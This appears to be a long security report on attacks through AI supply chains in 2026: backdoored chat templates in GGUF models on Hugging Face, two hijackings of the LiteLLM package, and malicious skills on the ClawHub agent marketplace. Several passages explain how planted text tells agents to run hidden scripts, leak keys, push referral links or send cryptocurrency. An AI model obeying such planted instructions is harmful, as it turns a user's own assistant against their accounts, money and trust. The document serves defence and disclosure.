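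Until late 2026, searches had found behavioural backdoors in templates only as experiments. Düzgün's scan in November was broader. It covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), and also checked the ends of files. It found two sets of models that people had apparently published to attack real users.

### Mir2k

An account named Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, meaning models altered to refuse fewer requests. People who want one usually have to get it from a stranger, because the original developer doesn't offer it.

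Both files contained a working model followed by a Windows program called ollie. Software that runs GGUF models skips anything after the weights, so the models behaved normally. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the published files.

At first the templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. The line would find the model file on the user's disk, extract ollie and start it. According to ThreatRoundup, Mir2k changed the templates again that day. The first command looked for the model only in a fixed download folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders, apparently because the attacker was still fixing mistakes.

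*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that neither loading the model nor chatting with it infected anyone. The user had to copy the line into PowerShell and run it. Many people would find a command at the top of every answer strange, especially if they had asked for a recipe. But someone who has just installed a local model may expect some setup work, and people often run commands that a chatbot suggests.

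If a user did run the command, ollie could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. It also targeted the cryptocurrency wallets Phantom and MetaMask, and it mined Monero while the computer was idle, when the user was less likely to notice. A scheduled task restarted the program every ten minutes, and ending its process crashed Windows. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that ollie could not read passwords protected by a newer form of encryption in Chrome.

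### Planting first and arming later

The attacker avoided suspicion when the models were new by publishing clean templates first. Anyone who read a template or tried a model then would have found nothing odd, and might have recommended the model to others. The models also collected downloads, which make a repository look safer to later visitors. The later change was only a few lines of text, and users who had already checked a model had little reason to check it again.

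The attack mainly threatened people who downloaded or updated the models from 26 November onwards. Copies downloaded earlier kept their clean template unless the user or their software fetched the model again. Users who still had a clean template had ollie on their computers but no command to start it.

Cornelißen and Faisal both date Mir2k's uploads to 22 and 24 November, and ThreatRoundup also writes that the account created its repositories on 22 November. GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 November for the first model and two days later for the second. All of them draw on Düzgün's report, so the 14 November date is probably a mistake. Düzgün found that the first files already contained ollie when Mir2k uploaded them, although 黃 writes that they were entirely clean.

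The Mir2k account seems to have planned more uploads. Twelve of its 14 repositories were empty and named after models that people expected companies to release, such as Qwen4-27B. Anyone searching for one of these models on release day might have found Mir2k's version first.

### timdedid

The other account, timdedid, published three models for people interested in hacking and security. ThreatRoundup reports that they were identical copies of one small Qwen model under different names. The files contained no hidden program, but two very common English words that begin many questions triggered the template to insert a false system instruction. The instruction was for any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window.

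Here the user did not have to copy anything, but the attack worked only if the user ran the model as part of an agent on Windows and the agent had permission to run commands. In an ordinary chat window, the instruction could not run anything. The model also had to follow the instruction, and the script still had to be available on the website. If the agent asked for approval before each command, the user had to agree.

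The choice of model probably made success less likely. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people normally choose for coding agents, and small models often make mistakes when they use tools. The trigger was also so common that a user would soon have seen the agent try something strange. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

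### Downloads and infections

Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of the two Mir2k models and 482 of the timdedid models. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, as Cornelißen points out, although Düzgün counts these downloads as more than 2,400 victims in his headline.

The number of users Mir2k infected is probably far lower than its number of downloads. Düzgün ran his scan on the day the account made its templates harmful, so many of the 1,946 downloads must have come earlier, and only users who ran the command were infected. The five models had 379 more downloads before Hugging Face removed them. Those copies had harmful templates, but some probably went to researchers who had read the report.

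On 29 November, after the models had been removed from Hugging Face, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, which runs its own model library. It had 173 downloads, and its hash matched that of the malicious file.

### Comparing and replacing templates

Templates are easier to check than weights because people can read them. Fogel and colleagues suggest extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one the original developer published, and they released a tool that does this. An added condition stands out in such a comparison, even in a long template. The downloaded file itself needs checking because the hub's page may show a different template.

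The comparison doesn't show whether a change is harmful or useful, though. Companies add their own instructions and volunteers fix errors, so someone has to read and judge each difference. The researchers themselves used an altered template, together with a safety-minded system prompt, to raise the share of malicious requests that models refused by 12.5% on average. Reviewing every change is easy for a company with a few models but impractical for a hub with hundreds of thousands.

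Hubs could instead search automatically for suspicious combinations, such as a condition on the user's words that adds a system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say this search would have caught their own altered models, but that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, looks for suspicious templates and data hidden after the weights, and can rebuild a clean file. Cornelißen, who had not tested the tool, advised users to read its code first and run it in isolation because it had appeared only two days earlier.

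Ordinary antivirus checks are a poor substitute. Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, notes that the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, which leaves out many language models.

A user can also ignore the template in the file and give the software a separate one that someone has reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends. This is probably the best protection for a company that uses a few well-known models, because it no longer matters what a stranger wrote in the file or changes later. But the replacement has to suit the model, or the answers will get worse.

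### Sandboxes and pinned revisions

Jinja2 templates can run Python code, so software needs to run them in a restricted environment, or sandbox. This blocks attacks like the one JFrog documented in old versions of llama-cpp-python.

A sandbox does nothing against Mir2k or timdedid, because their templates only added text to the conversation, which every template has to do. A user or an agent ran the harmful commands later, outside the sandbox.

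Pinning the model to its first revision would have protected users from the harmful template in Mir2k's second step, although ollie would still have been in the file. Because a pinned version may itself be harmful, Cornelißen recommends recording the hash of a version that somebody has checked, distributing exactly that file within a team, and checking every new version before using it.

Both campaigns also depended on a person or an agent running a command, so limits on commands protect even a user who has missed a malicious template. ThreatRoundup advises people never to paste a command from a model unless they understand it, and to keep agents with PowerShell access off computers that hold their real accounts. An agent in a separate virtual machine might still follow timdedid's instruction to run the script, but the script would find no passwords or wallets to steal.

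## Hijacking packages that AI developers already trust

An attacker who takes over an established package doesn't have to attract users, because the existing ones download the malicious version themselves, often in a routine update. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) distinguishes these takeovers from most malware on the registry, which arrives in new packages. The attackers either break into a project's release process or steal tokens from developers who install software that is already compromised.

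LiteLLM, the library behind the Mercor breach, is the best-documented case among AI packages, and attackers hijacked it twice. After the March 2026 attack, the maintainers rebuilt their release process. In October, an attacker used the rebuilt process to publish malware again.

### Why a gateway sits beside so many keys

If a company with ten applications and four model providers copied every provider's key into every application, it would soon lose track of the copies and of who was spending the money. Many companies instead run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes on all their requests to models. They store the providers' keys in the gateway's database and give each team a substitute key that works only at the gateway. An administrator can then set a spending limit for one team, or cut it off, without disturbing the others.

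This is safer in most ways, since few employees handle a provider's key. But it means one server can access all those keys, along with the database password, the master key that controls the gateway and often the server's own cloud credentials.

Other developers use LiteLLM as an ordinary library inside a program, and some have it without knowing, because an installer also fetches any other packages that a package needs. A package that arrives this way is called a transitive dependency. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) mentions agent frameworks and tool servers among the software that can bring LiteLLM with it. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that the library had about 92 million downloads a month from PyPI by October, and lists NVIDIA and Netflix among LiteLLM's users.

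### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua's free scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, according to Trend Micro. This makes it a useful way to reach other projects, because a scanner in a pipeline runs automatically and may be able to read the keys the pipeline uses to publish software.

The Trivy compromise began in late February with a misconfigured GitHub workflow, an automated task that ran when outsiders proposed changes to the project through pull requests. GitHub can give this kind of workflow access to the project's secrets, which is dangerous if the workflow also runs the proposed code. An attacker exploited the workflow to steal a personal access token (Akamai, 2026). Aqua then replaced its credentials gradually, which may have let the attacker keep that access.

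On 19 March TeamPCP used aqua-bot, an account for Trivy's automated tasks, to publish a poisoned version of the scanner on GitHub and in Docker registries. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) adds that the group tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that anyone with enough control over a project can move to different code. Pipelines that requested an old, trusted version by its tag therefore received the attackers' code, even though their owners had changed nothing.

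Four days later the group attacked Checkmarx. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* identifies one of the targets as KICS, another security tool that often runs near valuable credentials. KICS checks the files companies use to set up their servers. The group probably didn't need to attack Checkmarx to reach LiteLLM, although the LiteLLM malware contacted an address that imitated Checkmarx's name.

LiteLLM lost control of its package through Trivy, the scanner its pipeline used to check its own code. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explains that the pipeline had not pinned Trivy, so it could fetch the poisoned version. Every step also ran in a shared environment, where the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed, including permanent credentials for PyPI and for publishing Docker images.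 SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the security company Forcepoint, reports that the poisoned scanner searched the build machine's memory and sent the PyPI publishing token to the attackers.

TeamPCP then bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded its own packages directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it, like the readers of Thompson's compiler source. Comparing the source with the published package would have exposed the additions.

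Some early reports blamed a hijacked maintainer's account instead of Trivy, but the two explanations are compatible. LiteLLM suspected that someone had used credentials stolen through Trivy to take over a maintainer's PyPI account, and PyPI also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. The attackers apparently had more than that token, because Integrity360 describes them using maintainers' GitHub accounts, and a PyPI token doesn't work on GitHub. The Trivy route is the best-supported explanation, but it isn't proven. Dholakia and Jaff called it their "present understanding" three days after the attack, while Google's Mandiant team was still working to confirm it.

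### Code that runs on import and code that runs at startup

In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in one of the gateway's files. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the code ran when a program imported (loaded) the gateway module. A developer who installed this version but never imported that module might therefore have escaped the attack.

Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and a startup file, which Python reads every time it starts. Startup files have legitimate uses, such as telling Python where to find extra libraries, and they can contain code for Python to run. Once this file was installed, any Python program in the same environment started the malware, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Many programming tools are written in Python, so this could happen within minutes on a developer's computer.

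The malware in 1.82.7 ran only on import, while 1.82.8 used a startup file that runs whenever somebody uses Python. PyPI's statement that the malware "ran on install" is therefore roughly accurate for 1.82.8 but overstates the danger of 1.82.7. The difference matters most for transitive dependencies, which a developer may have installed for months without using, so code triggered by an import might never run.

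### What the March malware took and left behind

Both versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables. ITPro reports that they also searched for cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers. An administrator who noticed the traffic might have mistaken it for the gateway's normal activity.

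The malware was also designed to maintain the attackers' access to infected machines. It could install a system service that regularly checked the attackers' server for more programs to run. In a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that run applications together, it tried to start a program with extensive permissions on every server. Uninstalling LiteLLM didn't remove the service or these programs, so researchers at Sonatype, quoted by Help Net Security, advised that rebuilding an affected system from a known clean state might be the safest course.

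In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). The count covers organisations with any exposed data, which could be anything from one employee's password to the keys for a whole cloud account, so it doesn't mean that the attackers broke into 2,488 companies.

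### How a bug exposed the attack

The attackers had made a mistake in the startup file. When the malware ran, it started another Python process, which read the startup file and started the malware again. This repeated until the computer ran out of memory. Without this bug, the malware would have stolen the same credentials while the computer seemed to work normally.

The affected computer belonged to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how McMahon traced the problem to a 34,628-byte file in the newly installed LiteLLM package. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help examine a fresh copy in isolation. According to Willison (2026), Claude confirmed that the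 copy contained malicious code and suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI.

The attackers then tried to slow the response by flooding the public GitHub discussion of the malware with automated comments at 12:44 UTC. They also used maintainers' accounts to close the discussion as "not planned", a label projects normally give to requests they have decided not to act on. People checking for problems with LiteLLM at that point could have thought there were none.

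### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

According to LiteLLM's own reports, the malicious versions were on PyPI for "about 40 minutes". *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* (Shi's AI Notebook, 2026) gives 46 minutes and almost 47,000 downloads. But PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. It received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and needed another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package.

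PyPI's figure is more credible. Forty minutes after the first upload was 11:19, but Integrity360 puts McMahon's discovery at 11:48, and he could still download the malicious version while investigating. PyPI also ran the servers and took the package down. The shorter figure could do harm, because a company that installed LiteLLM at noon might conclude it was safe. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, and asks everyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

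The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs to run. The image was built from a list of pinned dependencies and didn't use the compromised packages from PyPI. People who built their own image that day with an unpinned LiteLLM didn't have this protection. Dholakia and Jaff's account suggests that users of the official image were also lucky, because the shared environment held the credentials for publishing Docker images too.

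### The key that nobody cancelled

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked its keys for cancellation. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the team then failed to cancel the master key.

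The platform needed access to GitHub because its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM had given it a GitHub command-line token, which GitHub's program stores at login so that the user doesn't have to enter a password each time. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. A separate account with few permissions would have been safer. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes the company's finding that an attacker used the leaked key on 10 October to extract the token and gain "owner-level access to all repositories".

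The attacker then submitted code that made LiteLLM's pipelines reveal more secrets, including similar tokens for two engineers. Together with the owner's token, these were enough to publish a release. Early on 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off a protection against unreviewed changes and alter the release workflow, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes. The altered workflow took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen different from the real BerriAI/litellm. One engineer's account approved the release, and another deleted the workflow's records afterwards.

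News reports from that week give a different origin for the tokens because they draw on LiteLLM's first explanation, that an attacker had broken into an internal gateway through a software flaw and found the tokens in its logs. Wang (2026) corrected this two days later in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, warning that some statements made during the investigation had been inaccurate or incomplete. The security company Socket found independent evidence of the lookalike repository, whose name appears in the Docker image's build records.

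### What version 1.107.0 did

The malicious release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the attacker also reached Docker users, because LiteLLM's pipeline built and published the images along with the package. From 11:46 to 14:20, the tags most people use to get a current image, including `latest` and `main-stable`, pointed to the malicious one. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry for companies were unaffected.

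Like version 1.82.8, the new release used startup files, and it worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. Starting Python just to check whether the package was installed would have set off the malware. Nobody has reported that the new release caused runaway processes like those that exposed the March attack.

The malware looked for the same kinds of secrets as in March, plus browser logins and the login files of the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read the providers' keys directly from the gateway's database. Socket warns that this shows the attacker's intent but doesn't prove that the theft worked on any particular gateway. A separate component checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of more code to download. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later.

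The attacker began using the stolen credentials about four and a half hours after the theft. Researchers at Wiz saw the attacker testing Amazon cloud keys to find out which AI models they could reach, and linked this to LLMjacking. The lawsuit against Storm-2139 left open whether sellers of model access get keys from poisoned packages. This attacker went from a poisoned package to testing model access in a single day, although nobody has shown that a sale followed. The attacker remains unidentified. The malware's similarity to the March version is not good evidence that TeamPCP came back, since anyone could have studied that version.

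### Why the repairs did not prevent October

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, replaced the permanent PyPI token with short-lived credentials, began signing its Docker images and moved releases to a private repository. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. Several of these changes would probably have stopped the March attack. But they protected against a poisoned tool getting hold of a publishing token, whereas the October attacker controlled the accounts that ran the pipeline.

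Short-lived credentials didn't stop the attack, because the real pipeline requested them and PyPI issued them as usual. Signing didn't help either. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so users who checked the image's signature would have found it valid. The requirement that a second engineer approve each release failed because the attacker had both engineers' tokens.

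The laptop rule might have stopped the attack, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. By then the attacker had held the owner's token for eleven days, and they published the malware within days of the change. The timing may be a coincidence, but the attacker could read all of LiteLLM's repositories and might have been watching for a chance. Even the full rule might not have stopped them, since an organisation's owner can usually change the rules.

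The most important failure was leaving exposed credentials usable, which had nothing to do with publishing. Aqua knew in March that its credentials had been exposed, and LiteLLM knew in May that its master key had been. Both companies started replacing them but left attackers at least one way in. A company may not know every system that depends on a key, and cancelling the key too early can break those systems. This gives people a reason to wait, and a leaked key that nobody has misused yet causes no visible problem.

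LiteLLM made another change on 15 November, when it began signing releases with Sigstore's method, which doesn't require a stored key. This change alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker never needed to steal a signing key.

### Other AI packages taken over in 2026

| Package | Date | Malicious release | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistralai, a Python library for Mistral's models | Found 11 May | 2.4.6 | Part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 npm packages |
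| Mastra, tools for building AI agents | June | Versions of more than 140 npm packages | Attackers used a former contributor's account |
| telnyx, a telephone library and not specifically an AI package | 27 March | 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | The same TeamPCP campaign as LiteLLM |

LiteLLM also passes requests to Mistral's models, but the attack on mistralai did not affect it because its developers had written their own code for contacting Mistral over the web instead of installing Mistral's library. The Decoder reports that Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, similarly recommends small custom-built solutions over long chains of dependencies. This is good advice for a program that connects to one or two providers, but a company that needs dozens would have to write and maintain most of a gateway itself, and would probably introduce its own security mistakes.

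### Short-lived publishing credentials

A traditional PyPI token works from any computer until somebody cancels it, so a thief can keep using it for weeks. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, doesn't require a stored token. The project registers the workflow that may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, PyPI checks its identity with GitHub or another supported service and issues a token that soon expires.

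Short-lived tokens would probably have stopped the March attack, because the poisoned scanner would have found no lasting PyPI token to steal. They work best when the publishing step runs separately from everything else, because a malicious tool in the same step could obtain a token and use it at once. PyPI also lets projects require a person's approval before each release, which helps as long as the attacker hasn't taken over that person's account.

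Trusted Publishing can also create a record, called an attestation, of where a package came from. If LiteLLM had already been using attestations, the March packages would have stood out because they did not come from its normal workflow. In October the Docker image's build records named the wrong repository. Software that required the exact name BerriAI/litellm could have rejected the image, but a person glancing at the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

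PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, but this is much less useful against stolen tokens. These normally work without the second factor because the developer has already logged in.

### Pinning and the 14-day rule

Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version was safe in both attacks, but many users had not. PyPI compared the downloads of the March malware with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, and estimated that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version. The estimate assumes that 24 March was a normal day, but even if it is only roughly right, it explains how an attacker can reach so many machines in two hours.

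Pinning LiteLLM alone doesn't cover the packages it depends on, or protect a developer who gets LiteLLM through another package. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package an application uses, including indirect dependencies. The installer then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A plain list of version numbers, such as the output of `pip freeze`, is weaker because it contains no hashes.

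The tools in a build pipeline need pinning as well. LiteLLM's mistake was to leave Trivy unpinned, but pinning trivy-action to a tag would have failed too, since the attackers tampered with nearly all of its tags. PyPI therefore advises maintainers to identify such tools by the hash of a particular version, because an attacker cannot make the hash point to other code. Docker tags carry the same risk. In October, the `main-stable` tag, which sounded safe, led to malware for two and a half hours.

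In July 2026 PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace an existing file, but a release can contain several files, such as one for each operating system. Before the change, someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that developers had trusted for months, and people who had pinned only the version number might have received it. The ban makes old version numbers safer to rely on, especially for people without lock files. It would not have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, because both attackers published new versions.

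### Waiting before upgrading

A developer can also set the installer to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. PyPI removed all three malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours of release, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out. Once set up, the delay also covers transitive dependencies and packages the developer installs on impulse, which a lock file for an existing application does not cover.

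Security companies examine new releases whether or not anyone else installs them, so a cooldown need not delay the discovery of malware. In October, several of them spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid. The package stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that, and a cooldown protects people during this gap. If everyone had waited in March, however, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer, because a user found it after it crashed his computer.

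Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. LiteLLM fixed several serious flaws in 2026, including one that could let outsiders into the management functions of some gateways without a login. The company argues that attackers can now use AI agents to study a published fix and work out how to exploit the flaw before users upgrade. The argument is plausible, though LiteLLM has a commercial interest in making it, since it has introduced a private registry that gives organisations the most urgent fixes early. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating dependencies, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

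The larger danger is that a delay of a few days turns into a habit of falling behind. FutureSearch (2026), McMahon's company, grew so wary after March that it usually stayed a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later deployed an old version with a bug that affected its billing, three weeks after LiteLLM's developers had fixed it. A fixed delay of one to three days, with an exception for security fixes, would have avoided both the malware in March and most of the wait for the billing fix.

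## Malicious add-ons for AI agents

In an add-on for an AI agent, an attacker can sometimes just write a request in ordinary English that tells the agent to steal something, whereas someone who hijacks a package has to write code to do it.

### Skills, connectors and extensions

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, such as summarising videos or tracking share prices. Its main file is SKILL.md, and the author can add scripts and reference documents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Only about one in ten included a code file, and the rest were almost entirely text.

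A connector links an agent to an outside service, such as an email provider or a database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 so that one connector could work with many agents. A connector gives the agent tools and their descriptions, and its code uses whatever keys the user has given it. Some connectors run on the supplier's server, where the supplier can change the code without sending anyone an update.

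An editor extension adds features, such as coding agents, to the program where a developer writes code. It is ordinary software that runs with the developer's permissions and often updates itself.

### From a request to a running skill

When a user asks OpenClaw for a skill that tracks parcels, the agent loads ClawHub's guide to installing skills and works out which skill the user means, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). If it is unsure, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result, so the user may never see the alternatives.

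Once a skill is installed, the agent checks whether the skill's description fits the task. If it does, the agent loads the skill's full text into the model's prompt, next to the user's request. The agent may then read files, run commands or send messages on the skill author's instructions.

The skill runs with the agent's permissions. A typical OpenClaw installation lets the agent run commands, read and write files and use the network by default, and Unit 42 found nothing that limits a skill to less than the agent's full authority. The parcel tracker can therefore reach every file, key and logged-in account that the agent can. A phone, by contrast, keeps each app's data separate and requires the owner's permission before an app uses the camera. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) describes marketplace skills as a routine way for agents to gain new behaviour and permissions.

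### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, soon after its developers renamed it twice. It had 3.2 million users by May, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). ClawHub let anyone publish a skill from a GitHub account at least a week old. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an attacker needed only the time to prepare one file for each attempt.

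*ClawHavoc*, by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) lists skills posing as cryptocurrency tools (111), YouTube utilities (57), updaters and Google Workspace integrations, as well as 29 with names close to ClawHub's own. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings to place their skills above genuine ones. Antiy CERT found manuals of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI, which made the skills look like serious work.

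The manuals' "Prerequisites" section listed an extra program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not scan, and macOS users got a command to paste into the Terminal. VirusTotal (2026) observes that many legitimate skills require similar setup steps, so users have learned to trust such steps. Antiy CERT adds that many OpenClaw users are programmers, who would be wary of a strange email attachment but are used to installing missing dependencies.

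On macOS, the extra program was Atomic macOS Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. It showed a fake prompt for the computer's password, then collected browser passwords, cookies, chat logs, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

Six of the 341 skills that Koi found were not part of the main campaign, and three of those could do harm without any further mistake by the user. Two searched Polymarket, a betting site, and their working code hid a command that opened a reverse shell during a normal search. The third gave weather reports but also read OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold keys to paid AI services, and sent the contents to the skill's author.

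### Why the counts range from 341 to 1,184

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit every skill then on ClawHub, and checked each finding himself. Antiy CERT instead examined the marketplace's upload history. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives an earlier, smaller count and covers both ClawHub and GitHub.

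| Count | Date in 2026 | Counting body | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 230 | 27 January to 1 February | Researchers cited by ThaiCERT | Malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub |
| 341 | 1 February | Koi | An audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Antiy CERT | Malicious packages in the upload history, including deleted ones |
| 824 | 16 February | Koi | Continued scanning as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 skills |
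| 206 | 31 May | Koc and colleagues | Automated "malicious" verdicts on the latest public version of each skill |

Antiy CERT has the highest figure partly because it included packages that ClawHub had already removed, and partly because the attackers kept uploading more. If Antiy CERT's timeline is complete, most of the 1,184 packages appeared after 31 January, so the four days between Koi's first count and Antiy CERT's substantially affected the totals.

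None of the figures measures the number of separate attacks. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the packages Antiy CERT identified, or 90%. Koi's list contains dozens of skills whose names differ only in a few random letters at the end, so the attackers were probably publishing the same few lures repeatedly.

The number of malicious skills on ClawHub rose between Koi's two counts, but their share of the marketplace fell from about 12% to about 8%. The figure of 206 is not evidence of a further fall, because it was produced by a different method. It comes from an AI model's verdicts and leaves out skills that ClawHub had deleted.

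Nobody has published how many victims there were. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, but the attackers inflated download counts, and most of the skills did harm only if someone also ran the extra program.

### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills. ClawHub automatically hides a skill after three users report it. Reporting helps only after someone has noticed a problem. An attacker with three accounts could also presumably hide a competitor's legitimate skill by reporting it.

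*OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by 9 February, OpenClaw had also begun sending every new skill to VirusTotal. VirusTotal runs its usual antivirus checks and has an AI model review the whole skill, including its instructions. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that a clean scan does not prove a skill safe, since harmful instructions in plain language match no virus signature.

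In June, OpenClaw added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. An AI reviewer named ClawScan now weighs the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code patterns before ClawHub publishes a skill. Each skill also has a card stating who published it and what it can do. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information instead of copying the publisher's description. OpenClaw later added a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes an earlier run of that scanner on nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills.

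Of the skills that at least one of the three original scanners flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, had expected the scanners to agree on most skills. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the marketplace, so ClawHub shows its findings as advice and does not block skills because of them.

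VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, and SkillSpector only 14. ClawScan used both scanners' results as input, so these counts partly reflect how much weight it gave to each and don't show that VirusTotal is the better detector. ClawScan labelled another 25,504 skills "suspicious", more than a third of the total. If some skills do harm through their instructions alone, they are probably in that group, along with many useful skills that need broad access.

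### Skills that passed the checks

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, before SkillSpector arrived, and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that had published them.

Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets, and used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc to deliver a macOS infostealer. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them and had no verdict on the other. A third skill hid an infostealer in an unusually large file, which many scanners skip. JFrog had publicly disclosed that skill in March, yet anyone could still download it in mid-May.

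The other two contained no conventional malware. One, a skill called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its author instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website before answering any financial question, and always to use its referral links, which earn a commission. The author could change the recommendations at any time by editing the website. The advice seemed to come from the user's own assistant, whereas readers of a comparison site, which also earns commissions, can see what kind of site they are on.

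The skill letssendit directed agents to send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator could buy the token first at the lowest price and then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 gives no earnings for either scheme. Still, money-radar is a real attempt to profit by altering an assistant's advice, a tactic researchers have otherwise mostly shown in experiments.

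Attackers have also copied useful skills and later added credential-stealing code to the copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found such copies, including one family with 1.7 million downloads.

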